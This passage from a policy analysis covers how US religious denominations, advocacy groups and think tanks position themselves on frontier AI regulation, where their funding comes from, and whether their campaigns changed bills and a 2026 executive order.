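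The signers also told Trump that he was "the AI President" and that they believed he led the world "by Divine Providence", as Quintanilla reported for the Christian website Crosswalk. Praise may have been a sensible way to reach him, but it made the appeal depend heavily on him. In September 2026 he dismissed alarm about AI as a "hoax", according to Angelus News. Members of an advisory council can't go to court if a president ignores it.

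### Other denominations

Statements from other traditions range from calls for government action to rules for a church's own offices.

| Body | Statement | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Baptist Convention | Resolution on AI and emerging technologies, June 2023 | Law in general terms, and a norm of honest and careful use |
| World Council of Churches | Statement on the unregulated development of AI, June 2023 | Law: churches should press their governments to regulate |
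| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | Guiding principles for the church's use of AI, March 2024 | A norm for its own work, including transparency, privacy and accountability |
| Jewish and Muslim signers of the Rome Call for AI Ethics | Signed January 2023 | Mainly norms for developers, with some support for new regulation |
| Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards | Ruling on AI and autonomous machines, June 2019 | A norm for observant Jews |

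In a resolution, the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, called on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with care. The call to regulate is significant because the denomination is conservative and often wary of federal power, but the resolution doesn't describe a specific rule. Southern Baptist resolutions express the view of the delegates at one annual meeting and don't bind local churches.

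The denomination's public policy arm had gone into more detail in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signers wrote that the public should help shape AI policy and that neither developers nor governments should set the norms alone. They gave government the task of protecting people from harm, which follows a common Protestant reading of Romans 13, where Paul describes rulers as God's servants for punishing wrongdoing. They also denied that people may ever hand governing authority to a machine. These principles leave room for a safety law but would make the signers suspicious of an agency that relied on AI to decide which models to approve.

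The World Council of Churches made the clearest call for law. Its members include large mainline Protestant denominations, such as the Episcopal Church and the United Methodist Church, and historically Black ones, such as the African Methodist Episcopal Church and the National Baptist Convention, USA. A church's membership in the council doesn't show that its leaders, let alone its congregants, would support a given American bill.

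At the other end of the range, the Latter-day Saint principles govern how the church uses AI in its own work. They start from the idea that AI should support a person's connection with God and never replace it. Following them doesn't commit an organisation to any position on SB 53.

The Rome Call began in 2020 as an agreement between the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, also signed it in January 2023. Its principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It also encourages new forms of regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. Like the White House commitments of 2023,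 it carries no legal penalty.

These statements agree that people remain responsible for what machines do. But most predate the 2026 breaches, and few address the questions now before Congress, such as when an incident report is due or who may suspend a model. A politician who claims that America's faiths support a particular bill is usually reading a detailed policy into a general principle.

### Religious arguments against strong regulation

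Some religious arguments favour limits on government. The best-known such argument about AI comes from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian scripture who deceives and rules the world before the end of history. The lectures were off the record, but newspapers obtained recordings and published excerpts.

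Thiel accepts that new technologies can be dangerous, but he argues that people who constantly hear about extinction will look for someone to protect them. A leader could then offer them "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in exchange for the power to control technology everywhere. The result would be a world government that nobody could escape. Thiel suggested that the modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, and he named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence, as the type of person he meant.

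Thiel's political point doesn't depend on his reading of scripture. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need a body with inspectors who could find every large collection of advanced chips and the power to force reluctant countries to comply. If that body became corrupt, its victims couldn't move to a country outside its control. The danger he describes would be harder to notice because it would come from people with good intentions.

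But the argument is much weaker against the rules that Congress and the states are considering. A California rule asking a company to publish a safety plan does not create a world government. Even the Sanders–Casar ban would create only a national department, although a national ban would give its supporters a strong reason to seek an international one. Pope Francis's treaty is closer to what Thiel fears. Catholics can answer him with *Pacem in Terris* (1963), in which John XXIII supported a worldwide public authority but wrote that subsidiarity must limit it, so that it would help states and not absorb them. It is unclear whether any real institution would respect that limit.

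Thiel's worry about concentrated power should apply to companies too. A firm that controlled the only superintelligent system might be as hard to escape as a world government, and its leaders wouldn't face an election. Thiel also has a financial interest, because Palantir sells AI software to governments and would lose business if they restricted its use. Amodei has an interest too, through Anthropic, but neither man's interest shows that his argument is wrong.

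Free-market Christians make a more modest argument, often citing *Centesimus Annus*, which John Paul II wrote soon after communism collapsed in eastern Europe. He defended enterprise and creativity and criticised welfare states that take over too much, arguing that they weaken people's sense of responsibility and produce bureaucracies that put procedure before the people they serve. Free-market Christians see invention as one way people use their God-given gifts, so they think a licensing office needs a strong reason to make an inventor wait for months.

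This is a good argument against requiring approval for harmless products. It's weaker against rules for catastrophic risk, partly because John Paul II also wanted a firm legal framework around the market. A duty to report a dangerous incident leaves responsibility with the company and, if anything, makes it answer for what it has done.

The Christian doctrine of sin can also support both oversight of AI companies and limits on the officials who oversee them. If all people are inclined to favour themselves, a chief executive shouldn't be the only judge of whether a profitable model is safe. But officials are no less sinful, and they could abuse a power to block models. In the 1940s, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made this a central argument for democracy, holding that nobody is good enough to have unchecked power over others. Applied to AI, his view supports outside auditors for companies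 and early access to a judge for companies that officials try to shut down.

Religious groups have a particular reason to want that second protection. Officials who can block a model can influence what it tells users about abortion, marriage or God. The Pillar reports that the bishops' task force hopes to protect religious liberty, as well as workers and families. A safety law that covered only specified dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, would give officials fewer excuses to interfere with religious speech than one that let them block any model they considered harmful.

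### The companies' talks with clergy

AP reports that AI companies have been seeking out religious leaders as the companies worry about the technology's dangers and debate how to build models with good morals. Some secular safety groups also work with clergy. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The same month, religious leaders and technology companies met to discuss a set of shared principles called the Faith-AI Covenant. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British internet safety minister who organised the meeting, said, "Regulation can't keep up with this."

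Her remark shows what critics dislike about such meetings. If clergy accept that law is too slow, they may settle for promises that no one can enforce. Appearing beside a bishop or a rabbi suggests that a company takes morality seriously, yet the company faces no fine if it breaks its promises. Privacy makes this worse. In September, about seven experts from four companies spoke with some 30 bishops for two and a half hours under the Chatham House rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. The Blaze, which takes these figures from a Religion News Service interview with Cantú, notes that the rule let people speak candidly. The rule also prevents the public from comparing what a company told the bishops with what its lobbyists told Congress.

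Shields is partly right that legislation is slow, since Congress still hasn't passed a frontier AI law. But a legal duty like the one in SB 53 can stay the same while developers update their own safety frameworks. A covenant would also have to keep up with changes in AI, and if a company ignored an outdated promise, the clergy could do little except object.

Cantú offers the best reply to the critics. He wants churchgoers, parents and teachers to put pressure on both the companies and the politicians, whom he describes as beholden to donors and other interests. Talking with engineers helps the bishops learn what to ask for. On 16 September they went from the companies' briefing to Congress, which suggests they don't think dialogue has made law unnecessary. Some of the companies also want legislation. Anthropic published a framework for binding federal rules within weeks of the encyclical's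 presentation, so its contact with the Vatican did not stop it from calling for legislation.

The bishops could still learn from these meetings without affecting any law. After the September briefing, the only bill they promoted at the Capitol was about children. If the briefings are informing their view of the law, the bishops should soon be able to tell Congress whether they want companies to report a loss of control within 72 hours, or to undergo an outside audit before training their next model.

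Clergy can also help developers decide how a model should respond when a user is grieving, thinking about suicide or asking whether God exists, which legislation does badly. Few people would want Congress to write those answers, but a rabbi or a chaplain who has sat with dying patients may have useful advice. However, a model that responds kindly to the bereaved can still gain access to another company's servers, and the clergy who advised on its responses would have no way of knowing.

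## What do civil-society groups want, and who funds them?

Churches can ask for guardrails and leave the drafting to others. Secular advocacy groups and think tanks do much of that work, publishing model rules and organising letters that members of Congress can cite. Most want binding external rules, but they disagree about whether a developer should need permission to proceed and about which harms matter most.

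### Groups that worry about catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which publishes the AI Safety Index, wants governments to require a licence before a company develops an AI system and another before the company releases it. In September, during a United Nations debate on AI, its president asked every country to adopt this requirement (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). He also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and for a halt to recursive self-improvement.

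Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) often signs letters with FLI but would not require a licence. ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The federal government would set safety standards and could tighten them over time, but could never let safety margins fall below those of the previous round. Its own examiners would check the developers, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could later share the work, but the government would always judge whether a developer's framework was adequate.

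Under ARI's plan an official could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last 45 days. ARI's plan itself would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But if a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they settled the matter, so a long dispute would leave it in much the same position as a company waiting for a licence.

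Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded, co-sponsored California's SB 53, a disclosure law, while FLI wants developers to be licensed. The two groups probably disagree more about what legislators will pass than about what would be ideal.

ControlAI, a group founded in Britain, wants to prevent superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing it for 20 years. ARI would allow increasingly capable models as long as each met the standards in force at the time, but ControlAI thinks some systems are too dangerous to build under any existing standard.

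### Consumers, workers, families and business leaders

Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants Congress to let states go further than federal law. It agrees with the free-market group Americans for Prosperity that the White House should publish its testing framework, but the two disagree about preemption.

The privacy group EPIC wants a federal law as strong as the best state laws, and would leave direct conflicts between federal and state law to the courts. ARI would settle more of these conflicts in advance. Under its blueprint, a developer that complied with federal law would automatically satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement.

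According to Lau and colleagues, the Tech Oversight Project has urged Democrats to question technology executives at hearings and to pass laws on social media, AI and data centres. It campaigns against the large technology companies, whereas Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents, will also work with them. Common Sense Media has advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. But in January 2026 it joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on children and AI.

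The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also wants states to keep the power to add their own rules. It disagrees on this with the White House and with free-market groups that are usually its allies on the right.

In an agenda published in October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called for stronger collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research. The unions want a say before AI changes their work. Leadership Now Project, which describes itself as a membership organisation of centrist business leaders, shares the concern about jobs. Its *AI and the Workforce* (2026) gives priority to better benefits and help for people changing jobs, which support workers after AI has changed their work.

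Lau and colleagues report that in November Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also published a roadmap that calls for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These proposals go beyond what any state law now requires.

### Divisions among free-market groups

Cato, TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute generally oppose new duties on developers and worry about conflicting state laws. At a panel in May, TechFreedom's Andy Jung warned that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast. At the same panel, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said the authority to preempt state laws ultimately lies with Congress. On that point he is closer to EPIC than to the Federal Trade Commission, which claims existing federal law already overrides some state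 rules.

Other think tanks on the right accept more regulation. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024) recommended mandatory incident reporting and oversight of training for "only the strongest models", more than a year before California enacted SB 53 and two years before the breaches of 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* said that autonomous systems would present risks to public safety unlike those of other technologies, and urged humility because experts disagree about how soon those risks will arise and how severe they will be.

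### The two joint statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence and released it on 22 October 2025. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. They include Prince Harry and Meghan, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and FLI later reported almost 65,000 signatures in a newsletter.

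The sentence doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or who would punish a company that went ahead anyway. It is also milder than the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, while the statement's ban would end when its conditions were met, so someone could sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradicting themselves.

The second text, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer, with 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentrated power, the human experience, liberty, and corporate responsibility. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January, and the institute launched it on 4 March. One principle repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Others would require outside review before a company develops a highly autonomous system it may not be able to control, and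 would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The declaration also covers children, monopolies and privacy, and its signers oppose legal personhood for machines.

The signatories listed on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, Bannon, Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed, although in 2025 he had asked Trump only for an advisory council, a much weaker measure.

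Such different people could sign partly because each found a cause of their own in the text. Unions got a principle on shared prosperity, and family groups got several on childhood. The drafters also avoided the hard question of who would enforce the rules. They wanted overseers with "genuine authority" to prohibit a system, but named no agency and rejected "government decree" along with corporate decree. Bannon, who once promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state", would probably not have signed a plan for a new federal department. Sanders has proposed one, yet both men were due to speak at the same Washington AI conference in September, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

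Signers agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so they may still have large disagreements. Project Liberty Institute noted that the provisions on liability and competition need more work. Fathom, another signer, has promoted a system that is in tension with the principle that developers should be liable for inadequate safety controls. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), written while Ball was a fellow at Fathom, proposes that developers who volunteer for private certification be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

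The list includes a travel website, a chess business and several organisations that appear twice, so its length is not a good measure of support.

Many of the same groups asked for much less in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by ARI (2026). The 20 organisations that signed it asked for binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to do more. They called these requests a minimum and left out the ban on superintelligence, the criminal penalties and any licensing requirement.

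| Organisation | Pro-Human AI Declaration | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Signed | Signed |
| Encode | Signed | Signed |
| ARI | One employee signed as an individual | Signed |
| ControlAI | Signed | – |
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed |
| EPIC | – | – |
| Tech Oversight Project | Signed | Signed |
| AFL-CIO | Its Tech Institute signed | – |
| Institute for Family Studies | Signed | Signed |
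| Common Sense Media | – | Signed |
| Leadership Now Project | – | – |
| Cato, Abundance Institute, TechFreedom | – | – |

ControlAI's absence from the letter is unsurprising, because the letter's proposals would let developers keep building more powerful models. But the absence doesn't prove that ControlAI disagrees with the letter, since the organisers may not have asked it to sign.

### Where the money comes from

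Most of these groups are charities, which must publish a yearly tax return called Form 990. The return shows how much a charity received and what it paid its leaders, but the public copy normally omits donors' names. To identify funders, outsiders therefore rely on what the groups and their donors choose to disclose.

FLI's money comes overwhelmingly from one gift. Its contributions rose from $0.48 million in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Almost all of the 2021 total came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. The institute had less than that to spend, because it recorded losses of about $214 million on selling assets in 2021 and 2022.

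A single donor supplied 99% of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025, according to its audited *Financial Statements*. The donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity that gave $45.2 million and has the institute's executive director on its board. The money probably came originally from Buterin's gift, since the institute describes part of that gift as an endowment.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions, and the institute takes no money from governments or AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of its five directors, has donated to it and was an early investor in Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest for an institute that grades Anthropic, though Anthropic's shareholders would be unlikely to welcome the licences and criminal penalties it wants.

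FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other organisations. It has funded Encode and the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed the funding when it covered the statement on superintelligence. Encode's *Donate* page also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, and the Heising-Simons Foundation. FLI and Encode therefore have overlapping donors. Encode refuses donations from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies but accepts them from those companies' ordinary employees.

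The consumer and labour groups mostly have other sources of funding. Union dues fund the AFL-CIO, and Public Citizen refuses corporate and government money. The Tech Oversight Project started with help from Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Omidyar Network also belongs to a coalition of foundations that has promised $500 million for work on AI and people, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

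On the free-market side, the industrialist Charles Koch helped found Cato, which now gets most of its income from individuals. Google has listed Cato and TechFreedom among the outside groups it supports. It has also listed Public Knowledge, which signed the September letter asking for binding standards, so Google's support doesn't show which side a group is on.

### Does the money change anyone's position?

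Critics of the safety groups say those groups speak for a few rich people who fear AI, while critics of the free-market groups say those groups speak for technology firms. A fair test of both charges is whether funding predicts a position that the group did not already hold. Donors usually choose groups that agree with them, so agreement alone proves little. It would be much stronger evidence if a group moved toward a donor's position soon after a gift and there was no better explanation for the change.

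The positions of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly don't appear to depend on its funders. In 2017, four years before Buterin's gift, it published principles that called for strict controls on self-improving AI systems. Its demands have grown since. It earlier advised the Senate to create a central federal regulator and impose strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was. It now wants licences and prison sentences too. But AI systems have also become far more capable since 2021, which explains the change at least as well as the gift does. Elon Musk provided FLI's early grant money but has gained little favour from it, since the institute's latest index gave his company xAI an F.

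Encode began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions and later took up catastrophic risk, as FLI and Tallinn would have wanted. Its list of funders has no dates or amounts, so we can't tell from it whether Encode became interested in catastrophic risk before or after it received the money.

ARI has also become stricter. Its *Our Priorities* page recommends a voluntary incident database, while its August blueprint would make reporting mandatory. ARI's president, Brad Carson, helped start the political network that received $20 million from Anthropic, but the blueprint differs from Anthropic's proposal. Its spending threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic proposed, and it gives the main checking role to government examiners rather than private evaluators.

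Judged by their earlier records, Cato and TechFreedom are also not simply mouthpieces for the technology industry. Cato dates from the 1970s and opposed regulation of many industries before any frontier developer existed. It also criticised the 2022 law that gave chipmakers billions of dollars in subsidies, which a mouthpiece would have welcomed. TechFreedom has argued against heavy regulation of the internet since 2010. The Abundance Institute opened only in 2024, so it has little earlier record, but Chilson made similar arguments in his previous jobs.

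Chamber of Progress, a centre-left group whose corporate partners have included Google and Amazon, seems the least independent of its funders. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Two days after the 2026 elections, it asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). By then Google had published its own proposal for federal legislation. The group may have followed its funders, or it may have adjusted to a Democratic majority. Opposing a state law while supporting a federal standard is also consistent if a group mainly wants one national rule.

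The charge that funders buy opinions is weak against both sides, but money can have a large effect without changing what a group believes. FLI spent nearly a hundred times as much in 2025 as in 2020. Buterin's money made FLI's views much better known, and a technology firm can do the same for a free-market think tank by paying for another analyst.

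## Have religious and civil-society campaigns changed policy?

Campaigners usually claim some of the credit when a bill changes soon after they write to Congress. They may deserve it, but legislators change bills for many reasons. A campaign plausibly influenced a decision-maker who changed course after it, cited it, and had no stronger reason to change.

This test can miss influence, because a senator may act on a bishop's phone call and never mention it. It can also give a campaign too much credit, because a politician who gave in to a donor would rather cite parents' concerns as the reason. But it is better than assuming that a campaign caused whatever followed it.

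By this test, campaigners have had the most success in protecting the states' power to regulate AI, and much less in persuading the White House to impose new duties on frontier developers.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

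The actions of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, are the best evidence that a campaign mattered. She had objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She then made a deal with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor. The deal would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and children's online safety. States would have had to accept the moratorium to get a share of $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure.

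Blackburn withdrew her support after an outcry from child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that critics thought the exemptions were weak because a state could still lose the power to enforce a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in sponsoring the amendment that removed the moratorium.

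This episode meets the test better than the other three. Blackburn abandoned her own compromise soon after campaigners attacked it, and Cruz complained that "outside interests opposed that deal". But she had other reasons to change her position. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worried about children's safety before the deal. The outcry probably persuaded her that the deal didn't solve a problem she already cared about.

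The 99–1 vote overstates what the campaign achieved. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after his compromise collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Senators have little reason to go on record for a measure they expect to fail, so the total doesn't show how many the campaigners persuaded.

Governors and attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, which makes it harder to tell how much credit the campaigns deserve. These officials were defending their own powers, and a Republican senator has good reason to listen to a Republican governor regardless of what advocacy groups do. Children's groups gave conservatives a reason to oppose the moratorium without seeming hostile to business.

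The influence of religious conservatives is harder to isolate. The Catholic bishops wrote to congressional leaders about AI three weeks before the vote, and their concerns included protecting children. But secular children's groups were making the same argument, so Blackburn could have been responding to either when she reversed her position. Cantwell gave a secular explanation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes her as saying that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws".

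Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from advocacy groups, attributes that defeat to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public. The groups have an interest in crediting their own side, but two failures in one year suggest that the first wasn't a chance result of a long night of voting. President Trump then turned to his December executive order, so the campaigners had blocked a statute without changing the administration's position.

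### Utah's HB 286

Utah did not enact HB 286, a bill by Representative Doug Fiefia that the White House opposed. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. A House committee had approved the bill unanimously.

The White House's one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated 12 February, calls the bill "unfixable" but offers no legal objection or amendment. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the Utah House majority leader, Casey Snider, had the bill set aside days later and that it never received a final vote. The bill never reached the state Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it was defeated there.

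The claim that the memo had influence is easy to defend under the test. Legislators stopped advancing a popular bill soon after receiving it. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could "understand some of the concerns" behind it and mentioned national security. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned national security, and he attributed the concern to the White House but did not explain it when asked, according to KUER (2026).

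Utah's Republican leaders had their own concern that state rules on how companies develop AI could drive those companies abroad, as Cabrera reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026). But that concern hadn't stopped the committee from approving the bill, so the memo better explains the timing.

Campaigners failed to revive the bill. ParentsRISE!, an online safety group, sent state leaders a letter from parents who called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that unelected officials in Washington were trying to kill it. Republican state lawmakers also signed a joint letter saying they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz (2026).

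Another of Fiefia's bills, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, did better and passed the House that month. It would require chatbots that simulate relationships to remind minors every hour that they aren't talking to a human, and ban them from encouraging minors to harm themselves. Both bills appealed to parents, but only HB 286 put duties on frontier developers. Concern for children can therefore help pass a rule about a product more easily than a rule about the company that trains the underlying model, even when the bill regulating the company also protects children.

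On 23 June Fiefia won a Republican primary for the state Senate, beating the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. A Utah Republican could evidently defy the White House on AI and still win his party's primary. But the result doesn't show that voters chose him because of HB 286. They may have cared about taxes, schools or the incumbent's record, and Fiefia was also known for a law that lets people move their data between social media services. The vote came four months after the bill stalled, so it could affect only what legislators do next. If Fiefia's colleagues decide that they can defy a White House memo without losing their seats, his next bill may go further.

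### The June 2026 executive order

The strongest religious involvement in any of the four episodes came just before the White House rejected what the campaigners wanted.

In mid-May 2026, Steve Bannon and about 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter urging the president to require government testing and approval of dangerous frontier models before release. The conservative group Humans First organised the letter. More than half of the signers were church leaders (about three dozen, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and attacked "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public.

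The administration was preparing a much milder order. The Washington Times (2026) describes the draft as inviting companies to give the government early access for up to 90 days. The Next Web wrote that the draft would have made a 90-day review mandatory, but the leaked text contradicts this. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance.

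Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. He feared that the voluntary review would work like a licence and slow down releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory, according to press reports summarised in Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

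Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk denied stopping the order and said he still didn't know what was in it, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. The evidence about Sacks is therefore stronger than that about Musk.

Trump changed course within hours of Sacks's call and gave much the same reason, saying he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. One source told Axios that the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation. But he had planned to sign despite that dislike, so the calls probably explain why he stopped that morning.

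Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a version with a 30-day review. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports few other substantive changes. So the objections shortened a voluntary review from 90 days to 30, which is a smaller retreat than making a compulsory test optional.

WIRED credits the order's revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several large AI companies had also told officials that the government couldn't put off an order forever. Trump approved it once he felt enough of the industry accepted the 30 days.

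The church leaders and their allies did not get mandatory testing or government approval. They may have made it politically harder for Trump to do nothing, since they were his own supporters. But Anthropic's Mythos model had already alarmed officials about cyberattacks, which better explains an order about cybersecurity. Industry had a veto over the details, and the religious campaigners played at most a small part in keeping the issue under discussion.

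### From a freeze on state laws to a federal floor

Representative Lori Trahan's change of position is more promising for campaigners, though it hasn't yet produced a law. In early June 2026 she and Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. By 19 November she was proposing a federal floor that would let stricter state laws stand.

Opposition to the freeze began at once. Tech Times (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO called its position a "hard no", and that Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America also attacked the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already run advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

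On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states sent Congress a letter opposing the proposed freeze on AI regulation. Massachusetts State Senator Michael Moore, a Democrat, and Ohio Republican Louis Blessing led the effort, according to Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). In the text published by ARI (2026), the signers, who included Fiefia, warned that the draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers" as the technology changed quickly. They also expected technology companies to use the provision to challenge state laws in court that its sponsors meant to leave alone.

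That week more than 130 organisations told Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", as quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). Trahan proposed nearly the same thing five months later.

Her first change came sooner, in July, when the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, barred states from adding duties in three areas instead of freezing all their laws on AI development. That was a partial win for the critics, but the narrower bar was permanent, the opposite of what the legislators wanted.

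The timing of the November change suggests that the election caused it. Trahan released her outline 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Before the election, she needed Republican support even to get a bill to the floor. Afterwards, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, she could consider advancing one without Obernolte. That is a stronger reason to abandon a compromise with him than a letter sent five months earlier.

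The election explains why Trahan could drop the ceiling better than why she wanted to, since a floor makes the bill harder to pass. Democrats still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Opposition within her own party was part of the reason. The Democratic co-chairs of the House commission on AI rejected the June draft the day it came out, before the state legislators sent their letter, so the letter can't have caused the co-chairs' opposition.

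The campaigns probably made it politically harder for a Democrat to defend a ceiling, and the election then removed the need to defend one. The state legislators deserve more of the credit than a list of their signatures would suggest, because some were Republicans and one of their two leaders came from Trahan's own state. But the campaigns have changed a sponsor's proposal and not yet a law, so it is too early to call this a success on the scale of the moratorium vote.

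### What the public wants

Campaigners often claim to speak for the public, and polls give that claim some support. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty per cent wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer such rules.

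More recent polls cover specific powers. Cochrane's *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey on mandatory safety testing. Kahn reports a Future of Life Institute survey on testing and on blocking dangerous models. Others cover data centres, including one that its researchers describe in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* and an NBC News poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

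| Pollster | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Safety rules or faster development | 80% chose safety rules, 9% speed |
| Institute for Family Studies | Reported 20 May 2026 | Americans, including Trump voters | Mandatory AI safety testing | 82% in favour; 90% of Trump voters |
| Future of Life Institute | Released 22 May 2026 | Republican voters | Government testing of models before release | 79% in favour |
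| Future of Life Institute | Released 22 May 2026 | Republican voters | Government power to block models that threaten national security | 87% in favour |
| Researchers writing in TPM | August 2026 | 1,000 adults | Building data centres in their community | 65% opposed |
| NBC News | October 2026 | Voters | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |

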